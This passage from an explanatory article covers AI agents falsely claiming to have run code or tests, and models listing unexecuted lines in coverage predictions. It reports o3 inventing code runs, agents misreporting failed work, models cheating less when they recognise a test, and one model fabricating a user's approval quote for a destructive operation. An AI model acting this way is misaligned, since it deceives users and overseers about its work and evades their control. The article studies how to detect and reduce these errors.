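The best-known early case dates from April 2025, when the nonprofit research lab Transluce described its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, yet it often said that it had run Python to get its answers. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and said that it had tested the number with a program. When the user challenged the error, o3 said that it had copied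 the number incorrectly. In another conversation, it said that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Because o3 had no code tool, these claims had to be false, and nobody needed to search a log to confirm it. Transluce found similar claims in OpenAI's other reasoning models, more often than in its GPT models. One explanation it suggested was that the reasoning models could no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model had no record of its reasoning and may have made up a likely story, such as running code on a laptop, as a programmer might say.

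### Rates in system cards

Newer models have since replaced o3, and some developers now publish measurements of false reports in their system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often an automated classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. The episodes came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. On a shared set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The rates for other recent Claude models were between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent.

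The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. The measured rates also cover any false report about the work, so the share involving unrun code or tests is unknown.

A test from earlier in the year produced very different numbers. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes having models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2 per cent of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 3.7 per cent.

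Sonnet 4.6's rate on this test is about 140 times its rate in training. Much of the gap must come from the choice of situations. The June test always gives the model bad news to report, while many training episodes presumably end in success and give it little reason to misreport. The two rates may also measure different things, since a summary could be dishonest by leaving out failures without claiming that anything ran. A rate of false reports is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

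The June card also describes problems in ordinary use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarises the card's account of 886 sessions inside Anthropic, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in real work, but not of how often it occurs.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the result. One score covers "false completion claims", where the model says a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did better on this score than earlier models. But the score is an average over sessions on every subject, including many where the problem would hardly arise, so readers can't convert it into a share of false claims, and Anthropic recommends using such scores mainly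 to compare models.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the newer Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

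An outside experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are rates of cheating, not of false reports, and peralice calls the work tentative. If false reports respond in the same way, a model that recognises an audit as a test would look more honest than it is.

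The same experimenter also found false reports. An automated grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's account of them was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. The numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the model's account, which changed what the solutions did. On peralice's reading, Fable 5.2 overstates its work about as much as Opus 5.5 does, even though it cheated on only about 10 per cent of benchmark runs, against about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5.

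The training rates above are for the previous version of the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the newer model's November card, which has sections on honesty, impossible tasks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded).

### Checking a report against the log

To check an agent's report, a tester splits it into separate claims, looks for an event in the log that matches each one, and compares the reported result with the recorded output. Suppose an agent has been working on `label` and the log contains three tool calls:

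| Step | Tool call | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `label.py` | Saved |
| 2 | Run `test_label.py` | 4 passed, 1 failed |
| 3 | Edit `label.py` | Saved |

The agent then reports: "I edited `label`, ran the full test suite, and all 5 tests pass. Line coverage is 100 per cent."

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It edited `label` | Steps 1 and 3 | Supported |
| It ran the full test suite | Step 2 ran one test file | Overstated, if the project has other test files |
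| All 5 tests pass | Step 2 had a failure, and no test ran after step 3 | Unsupported |
| Coverage is 100 per cent | None | Unsupported |

The third claim could still be true, because the last edit may have fixed the failing test. Looking only for a test run would lead a checker to accept the claim, so a checker also needs to consider the order of events.

The first step can be the hardest, because reports are often vague. "I verified the fix" might mean that the agent ran the tests or only that it reread the code. The log can also be incomplete, since one command may start a script that runs hundreds of tests, and an agent may hand the testing to another agent with a separate log. Even a complete log shows only that a command produced some output. If the agent wrote a script that prints "5 passed" without testing anything, the output would still match the report.

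### AgentLTL's grounding test

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, automate part of this check. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about an agent's log, which records the name, arguments, result and position of every tool call. Its grounding rule takes the names, file paths and numbers in an agent's final answer and requires each to appear in the output of some tool. In symbols, with *a* for the answer and *τ* for the log:

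for every *e* in ent(*a*), *e* is in out(*τ*)

Here ent(*a*) is the set of names, paths and numbers in the answer, and out(*τ*) is the set found in the tool outputs. The program extracts ent(*a*) by matching text patterns and out(*τ*) by parsing the outputs.

Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on 160 questions about where 16 Python projects define particular functions and classes. Three models could list folders and read files to find the answers. Some runs used an ordinary prompt, and others used a strict one that told the model to answer only from what it had retrieved or refuse. For comparison, a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read each question, log and answer, then decided whether the log supported every factual claim.

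The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6 per cent of 1,917 runs, which sounds respectable. But the rule passed only 20.9 per cent of the answers and the judge only 6.4 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.09. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
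| Passed the grounding rule | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Failed the grounding rule | 3.9% | 75.2% |

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats a match as necessary but not sufficient. The breakdown supports "not sufficient", but a match can't have been necessary, because more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. The disagreement doesn't show whether the judge or the rule was right, since nobody reports checking the judge against human readers.

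An answer can also be correct without support from the log. With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models gave correct but ungrounded answers in about half their runs. Elkoussy and Perez think the models were recalling well-known projects from training, and correct answers did become rarer for less popular projects. Such an answer is like a correct claim that the tests pass from an agent that never ran them.

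The strict prompt made more answers pass the rule, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals. A refusal passes automatically because it names nothing to check. The claim "I ran the tests and they pass" would pass for the same reason, even if the log were empty.

Including numbers in the report would help only partly. If a tool recorded "4 passed, 1 failed", the false report "1 passed, 4 failed" would satisfy the rule because it contains the same numbers. A number could also match an unrelated output, such as a line number in a file. But an honest report of an 80 per cent pass rate, calculated from the recorded counts, could fail because no tool printed 80. Elkoussy and Perez tested answers about where code is defined, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the rule detects false claims of having run tests.

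Other AgentLTL rules suit such claims better because they can require particular calls in a particular order. One example in the paper requires every search to be followed at some point by a citation. A tester could similarly require every edit to be followed by a test run, and the log above would violate that rule at step 3. The rule would still check the agent's procedure rather than its report, so an agent that skipped the tests and admitted it would break the rule without having claimed anything false.

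### Do the two errors share a cause?

In both errors, the model reports what is plausible rather than what it observed. A model listing the lines executed in a run it never saw, like an agent describing a test it never started, writes what such reports usually contain. These reports are often correct because most lines in short programs run and most finished coding tasks end with passing tests.

Halstead and Westover describe a case that comes close to combining the two. They gave o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, some code and asked for its result, insisting that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Models given tasks beyond their abilities sometimes claim to have done them anyway. If a model guesses instead of working through the steps, it may be wrong about what the program does, and it also misreports its own work when it claims to have followed the algorithm.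 Checking a tool log would not settle whether it followed the algorithm, because the model would have done that work in its written reasoning.

Halstead and Westover read o3-mini's reasoning as evidence of intentional deception. They argue that OpenAI's training method, which teaches models to reason about written policies before answering, could predictably produce such behaviour. They also propose other explanations, and experiments to tell them apart. They note that without access to the reasoning, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception.

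The strongest reason to think the two errors have different causes is that training may reward only false claims of having run code. A grader who sees only the final report may give "all tests pass" more credit than "I didn't run the tests", so training could teach a model to claim success. Exact-match scoring offers no similar benefit for listing a comment as an executed line.

Some false reports also help the model complete its task. In one incident in Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a destructive operation that would have freed computing power for its experiment. It supplied a quotation of the user's approval that the user had never written. Anthropic also reports that studies of Mythos 5.1's internal activity found signs of "knowing fabrication", as in earlier models. There is no comparable evidence of knowing fabrication when a model lists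 line 3 of `label`, a comment, as having run.

The model also needs different information to avoid each error. An agent can usually see its own tool calls, so it doesn't have to work out whether it ran the tests, but a model predicting coverage often has to trace values and conditions. The difference is smaller for comments, because the comment marker is in the prompt, just as tool calls are in the agent's history. It is also smaller in very long tasks, where software may replace the early history with a summary and the agent may lose the record of what it ran.

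The two behaviors probably have overlapping causes when a model can't observe a run and guesses a likely answer, as o3 seems to have done. When an agent has the tools to run tests but skips them, rewards for appearing to finish are a better explanation. Those rewards don't explain why a model would report that a comment was executed.

None of the studies described here correlates the two errors across models. The published figures don't allow that comparison either, because the four models whose coverage errors Hasanov and colleagues labelled do not appear in Anthropic's comparison of training episodes. Roughly one in ten DexBench answers contained a non-executable line, while the 0.18 per cent figure is a share of training episodes, so the rates don't show that the first error is more common than the second.

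Establishing a correlation would require testing many models on both tasks and adjusting for general ability, since stronger models may do better at everything. An experiment within one model would give better evidence about causes. Researchers could train a model to report its actions honestly, with no coverage problems in the training, and then measure its hallucinated-line rate again. If the model stopped making false test reports but still listed comments as executed, a shared cause would be hard to defend.

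## What reduces the error?

A remedy that keeps comments out of a model's list of executed lines may not keep out a statement after a `return`. The simplest remedies change only the instructions or edit the finished list. Others guide the model's reasoning or train it on records of real runs. Running the program makes the prediction unnecessary.

### Defining "executable" in the prompt

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt saying which lines count as executable. This should be enough if a model lists line 6 of `label` because it classes `else:` as executable. It is less likely to help a model that fills in every number between 1 and 4, because that mistake doesn't come from a wrong definition of "executable".

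One worked example is a poor substitute for defining which lines are executable. The DexBench prompt included an example, but the four commercial models still listed non-executable lines in roughly a tenth or more of their answers. No published study appears to have repeated the test with a definition added, although doing so would take few resources.

The rule doesn't help with line 9, `print("done")`, because that line is an ordinary statement. To leave it out, a model has to work out that both branches return before reaching it. The prompt could also tell the model to leave out unreachable lines, but the model would still have to find them.

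### Filtering the finished list

Software can apply the same rule after the model has answered. A filter can use Python's built-in parser, which turns source text into a tree of statements with line numbers. Comments and `else:` have no entry of their own in this tree. A docstring does, because it is parsed as a string statement, so the filter needs an extra rule to remove it. A stricter filter compiles the program and keeps only lines that appear in the compiler's line table, where coverage tools find their executable lines. Both filters work without running the program or installing the libraries it imports.

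Suppose a model answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 for `label(25)`, which includes all four impossible lines:

| Filter | Lines left |
|---|---|
| Delete comments and blank lines | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Keep lines where a statement starts, except docstrings | 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| Keep lines in the compiler's table (Python 3.10 or later) | 1, 4, 7, 8 |

The parser-based filter removes lines 2, 3 and 6 but leaves line 9, because a parser doesn't check whether execution can reach a statement. The compiler happens to discard line 9, but both filters would keep a `print` under `if len(str(x)) < 0:`, even though it can never run either.

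A filter also has to follow the same convention as the coverage record. For example, SlipCover should count lines 13 and 14 as executed in the DexBench assertion that spans lines 13 to 15. A filter that keeps only the first line of each statement would delete line 14 and make a correct answer wrong. A filter that uses the compiler's table would keep both lines and remove only the closing bracket on line 15.

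Filtering out non-executable lines improves the score but not the model's understanding of the program. The answer 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 becomes correct, but the model may still describe the comment as a step when asked to explain the run. The answer 1, 4, 5, 6 becomes 1, 4, 5, which still follows the wrong branch. Filtering can also hide a mistake. If a model identifies line 7 but writes 6, its answer changes from 1, 4, 6, 8 to 1, 4, 8, and the wrong line number looks like an omission.

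Filtering is still worthwhile for someone who needs only the list. The DexBench error labels suggest it could raise Grok-4's exact-match score by up to 17 points.

The restriction can also come before the prediction. A prompt could list the executable lines of `label` (1, 4, 5, 7 and 8) and have the model pick the ones that ran. *CodeFlow* builds a similar restriction into the predictor. It represents the program as a control-flow graph, a map of the paths execution could take, and predicts coverage for each node. A comment normally has no node, so the predictor can't mark it as run.

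### Planning the run first

Dhulipala, Yadavally and Nguyen (2024), in *Planning to Guide LLM for Code Coverage Prediction*, tried to improve the model's reasoning instead of its finished list. Their method, which has the names CCPlan and CodePilot, works like this:

1. The prompt explains the marks `>` for executed and `!` for not executed.
2. It shows an example program with a plan that the researchers wrote by hand. Each step of the plan covers one kind of statement, such as a branch, loop or function call, and explains whether it will run.
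3. It shows the coverage of the example program.
4. The model writes a similar plan for a new program, then marks each of its lines.

For `label(25)`, a plan would note that 25 is not 0, so line 5 is skipped and lines 7 and 8 run.

Dhulipala and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on altered versions of programs submitted to coding competitions. They compared it with prompts that had no plan and with CodeExecutor, a smaller model trained on execution traces.

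| Method | Whole program right | Statements right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeExecutor | 41.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no example | 41.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5, one example without a plan | 43.0% | 84.6% |
| One example with a plan, in two prompts | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| One example with a plan, in one prompt | 51.0% | 87.5% |
| Several examples with plans, in one prompt | 55.2% | 89.2% |

In the fairest comparison, where both prompts contained one example, adding a plan raised accuracy on whole programs by eight percentage points. The gain shrank to little more than one point when the model wrote the plan in one prompt and marked the lines in another. Dhulipala and colleagues suggest that the model retains more information when it does both in a single answer.

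Most of the improvement came from branches and function calls. With one example in the prompt, adding a plan raised the share of correctly predicted branches from 58 to 64 per cent and of function calls from 80 to 86 per cent. Predictions for loops hardly improved. In an illustration from the paper, GPT-3.5 without an example marked both sides of two `if` statements as executed, but it labelled every line correctly with a plan. Planning can therefore stop a model from reporting that unexecuted lines, such as line 5 of `label`, were run.

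Planning may not help with line 6, because the example plans treat `else:` inconsistently. In one, a program tests whether 15 is even, and the plan says that `else:` "will be executed" along with the statement below it. In another, the statement under `else:` runs, but the plan says that `else:` does not. A model that copied the first example would list line 6 for `label(25)`, which DexBench would count as a hallucination. Dhulipala and colleagues credit planning with reducing hallucination, but their scores combine all kinds of wrong labels.

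They also checked 100 of the model's plans by hand. Three-quarters were entirely correct, as were 90 per cent of the individual steps. The final answer doesn't always follow the plan, though. In one printed example, `w -= 1` belongs to the branch not taken. The plan lists it as executed, but the answer correctly marks it as missed.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and the gain may be smaller for newer models that already reason before answering. The DexBench prompt also includes an instruction to analyse the execution paths first, but models still listed non-executable lines.

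### Choosing from a list of possible runs

CRISPE, a 2025 successor to CCPlan, adds a check to the plan. It supplies a list of all the sets of lines that a run of the program could cover. As the model works through the program, it compares the lines covered so far with these options to see whether its reasoning still leads to one of them. For `label`, the list would need only two options:

- 1, 4, 5
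- 1, 4, 7, 8

A model that has to choose one of these can't report a comment or line 9. It can only choose the wrong branch.

This protection depends on what the options contain. If whoever wrote them followed the CCPlan example that counts `else:` as executed, the second option would be 1, 4, 6, 7, 8. Hasanov and colleagues tested CRISPE's prompt on DexBench with GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4, but don't specify whether their options included lines like `else:`. They do report consistently high exact-match scores for both models with the full prompt. An exact match required the same lines as SlipCover's record, so the list must usually have included an option without comments or bare `else:` lines.

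Unreachable lines are harder to exclude. A list built from the program's paths would leave out line 9, because no path leads to it. But some options could include lines behind conditions that are never true if the list's creator didn't check whether conditions contradict each other.

The list also makes the task easier, because a random guess between two options is right half the time. But the list can grow quickly, since a program with ten independent `if` statements can have 1,024 possible sets of executed lines.

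Hasanov and colleagues measured the list's effect by removing it from the prompt. They report a "drop" of 677.6 per cent for Grok-4 and 25 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, probably calculated as percentages of the lower score. If so, Grok-4 scored about 7.8 times as high with the list as without it, and removing the list reduced its score by 87 per cent and GPT-5 Mini's by 20 per cent.

These figures show how much the models depended on the list when they had CRISPE's long prompt. They don't show that the long prompt with the list is better than a simpler prompt, since Grok-4 also did well with DexBench's ordinary prompt, which has no list. Hasanov and colleagues didn't label the errors in this experiment, so the number of non-executable lines the list removed is unknown.

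### Training on execution traces

Ordinary source code doesn't show which lines run, but an execution trace does. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model called Code World Model partly on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between the values of the local variables and the text of the line that Python executes next. A simplified trace of the body of `label(25)` would be:

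| Variables | Next line executed |
|---|---|
| `x` = 25 | `if x == 0:` |
| `x` = 25 | `y = x * 2` |
| `x` = 25, `y` = 50 | `return "other"` |

The model's input also includes the source code, with the comment, the `else:` and the final `print`, but none of these appears in the trace as an executed line. Across millions of functions, this should teach a model to exclude such lines without a written rule. Because the model writes each line's text instead of its number, it can't produce a false line by miscounting or filling in a range of numbers.

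The team measured the effect of the traces by training smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without them. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting the output of CruxEval programs from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. The success rate at fixing real software bugs barely changed, from 18.6 per cent without traces to 18.4 per cent with them.

The full-sized model also predicted whole traces. On average, it gave exactly the right executed line for 96.5 per cent of the steps in CruxEval programs and 98.0 per cent in a separate set of functions. This is the closest these studies come to measuring hallucinated execution, but *CWM* doesn't separate lines that can't run from other possible errors, such as wrong branches or miscopied text. Lines that can't run therefore made up at most about 3.5 per cent of steps in CruxEval, the source of most DexBench programs. That figure can't be compared directly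 with DexBench's share of flawed answers, because one answer covers many steps.

Traces are less informative about unreachable lines, because each one describes a single run. A trace of `label(25)` omits lines 5 and 9 alike.

In a related test, the team asked models whether each of 230 programs stops on every possible run. When allowed to reason, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, were both right 94 per cent of the time. When they had to answer directly, Code World Model scored 37 per cent and Qwen3-32B scored 49 per cent, while always answering "stops" would have scored 50 per cent. Training on traces gave no visible advantage here, although the two models differ in many other ways.

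In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program. They recorded runs with `sys.settrace`, then sampled commands such as stepping to the next line or jumping to a breakpoint, a line where the program should pause. The models learned to predict the program's state after each command.

If execution never reaches the breakpoint, the correct prediction is that the program ends. A tester could therefore check for hallucinated execution directly by setting a breakpoint on line 9 of `label`, which is unreachable. A model that predicted a pause there would have reported that the line ran. Testing comments this way would take more care, because Python's own debugger doesn't allow breakpoints on them.

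Beck and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state exactly more than 90 per cent of the time for four of the main commands, including the breakpoint. Most errors were in the values of variables, and the models predicted the source line reliably. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the run. On CruxEval, the model predicted 83.2 per cent of outputs correctly when the prompt set a breakpoint on the `return` line, but this line does run, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles unreachable lines. Beck and colleagues don't report a separate score for those.

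In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite traces as explanations in ordinary English. They discarded explanations that led to the wrong output, which left about 80 million explanations of general Python functions. Training on these raised output prediction scores on CruxEval from 37.5 to 68.0 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 75.5 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

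They then used reinforcement learning, giving the models +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. When the models used their predictions to choose among several of their own solutions to programming problems, the share of correct solutions rose by up to 5.5 percentage points.

Neither stage directly discourages hallucinated execution. The output check accepts explanations in which the program "goes through the else" or a comment counts as a step. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts "other" for `label(25)` gets the full reward even if its reasoning includes line 9.

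**Rewards for intermediate steps.** Two other training methods do check the reasoning that leads to the output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, inserted `print` statements into programs and trained a model to predict the program's state at each one. They argue that rewarding only the output lets models reach correct answers through inconsistent reasoning. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes training with questions, built from real traces, about variable values or which statement runs next.

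The *ExecVerify* questions about the next statement are the most relevant to hallucinated execution. After line 4 of `label(25)`, the only correct answer is line 7, so a model that answers with line 5 or the bare `else:` gets no reward. Neither study reports a rate for non-executable or unreachable lines, so it is still unclear whether this method reduces the number of lines wrongly listed as executed in a full coverage answer.

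### Running the program

If the program can run, a coverage tool will return 1, 4, 7, 8 for `label(25)` without any prediction. This removes all hallucinated lines, wrong branches and omissions, leaving only faults in the tool and disagreements about its conventions. An agent with terminal access can often run the tool with one command. The user should receive the tool's own list, because an agent can miscopy a result or claim a run that never happened.

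Recording coverage adds little overhead with a fast tool such as SlipCover. Getting the program to run can take far more effort. Maimon and colleagues note the need to set up an environment, install dependencies and isolate the code from other systems. Some programs are also slow, and Maimon and colleagues give the example of MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks on which a run can take up to nine hours.

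Meta's team dealt with these problems when collecting traces for Code World Model. It built more than 35,000 containers, each holding a software project and everything needed to run it. The team used a language-model agent to set up some of them and reused the projects' own automated build instructions for others. Older versions of a project could still fail because the container held the dependencies of a newer one. The team tried up to 40 older versions of some projects and kept at most four successful ones from each.

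**Incomplete code.** A fragment from a forum post or a code review may call functions that it doesn't include. A programmer or a model can write stand-ins, but the coverage record then describes a run with invented values. If a missing function should have returned 0 and the stand-in returns 25, `label` takes the wrong branch. Beck and colleagues suggest using a neural debugger for such code, but nobody can check its prediction against a real run.

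Running a program might have side effects, such as deleting files, sending messages or charging a customer. An isolated environment prevents the damage but can also change which lines run. For example, a program that can't reach the network may execute its error-handling code instead of the usual branch.

A coverage record describes only the recorded runs, so it can't show that no other input would reach line 9. Programs that depend on the time, random numbers or the order of parallel tasks may also run different lines on the same input.

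### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | Which false lines it can remove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | One added rule | Comments, docstrings and `else:`, if the model follows the rule | No published test |
| Parser filter | Code that parses | Comments, docstrings and `else:` | Follows from how parsing works; could add up to 17 points to Grok-4's DexBench score |
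| Compiler filter | Code that compiles | The same, plus simple unreachable lines such as line 9 | Follows from how the compiler works |
| CCPlan | A worked example with a plan | Mainly missed lines | Exact match rose from 43 to 51% with GPT-3.5 |
| CRISPE | A list of possible coverage sets | Any line that appears in none of the sets | High scores for two models, but no count of false lines |
| Training on traces | Many recorded runs and the ability to train the model | Possibly all kinds | Better prediction of outputs and executed lines, but no separate rate for impossible lines |
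| Running the program | A working environment and an input | All kinds, for that run | A direct record of the run |
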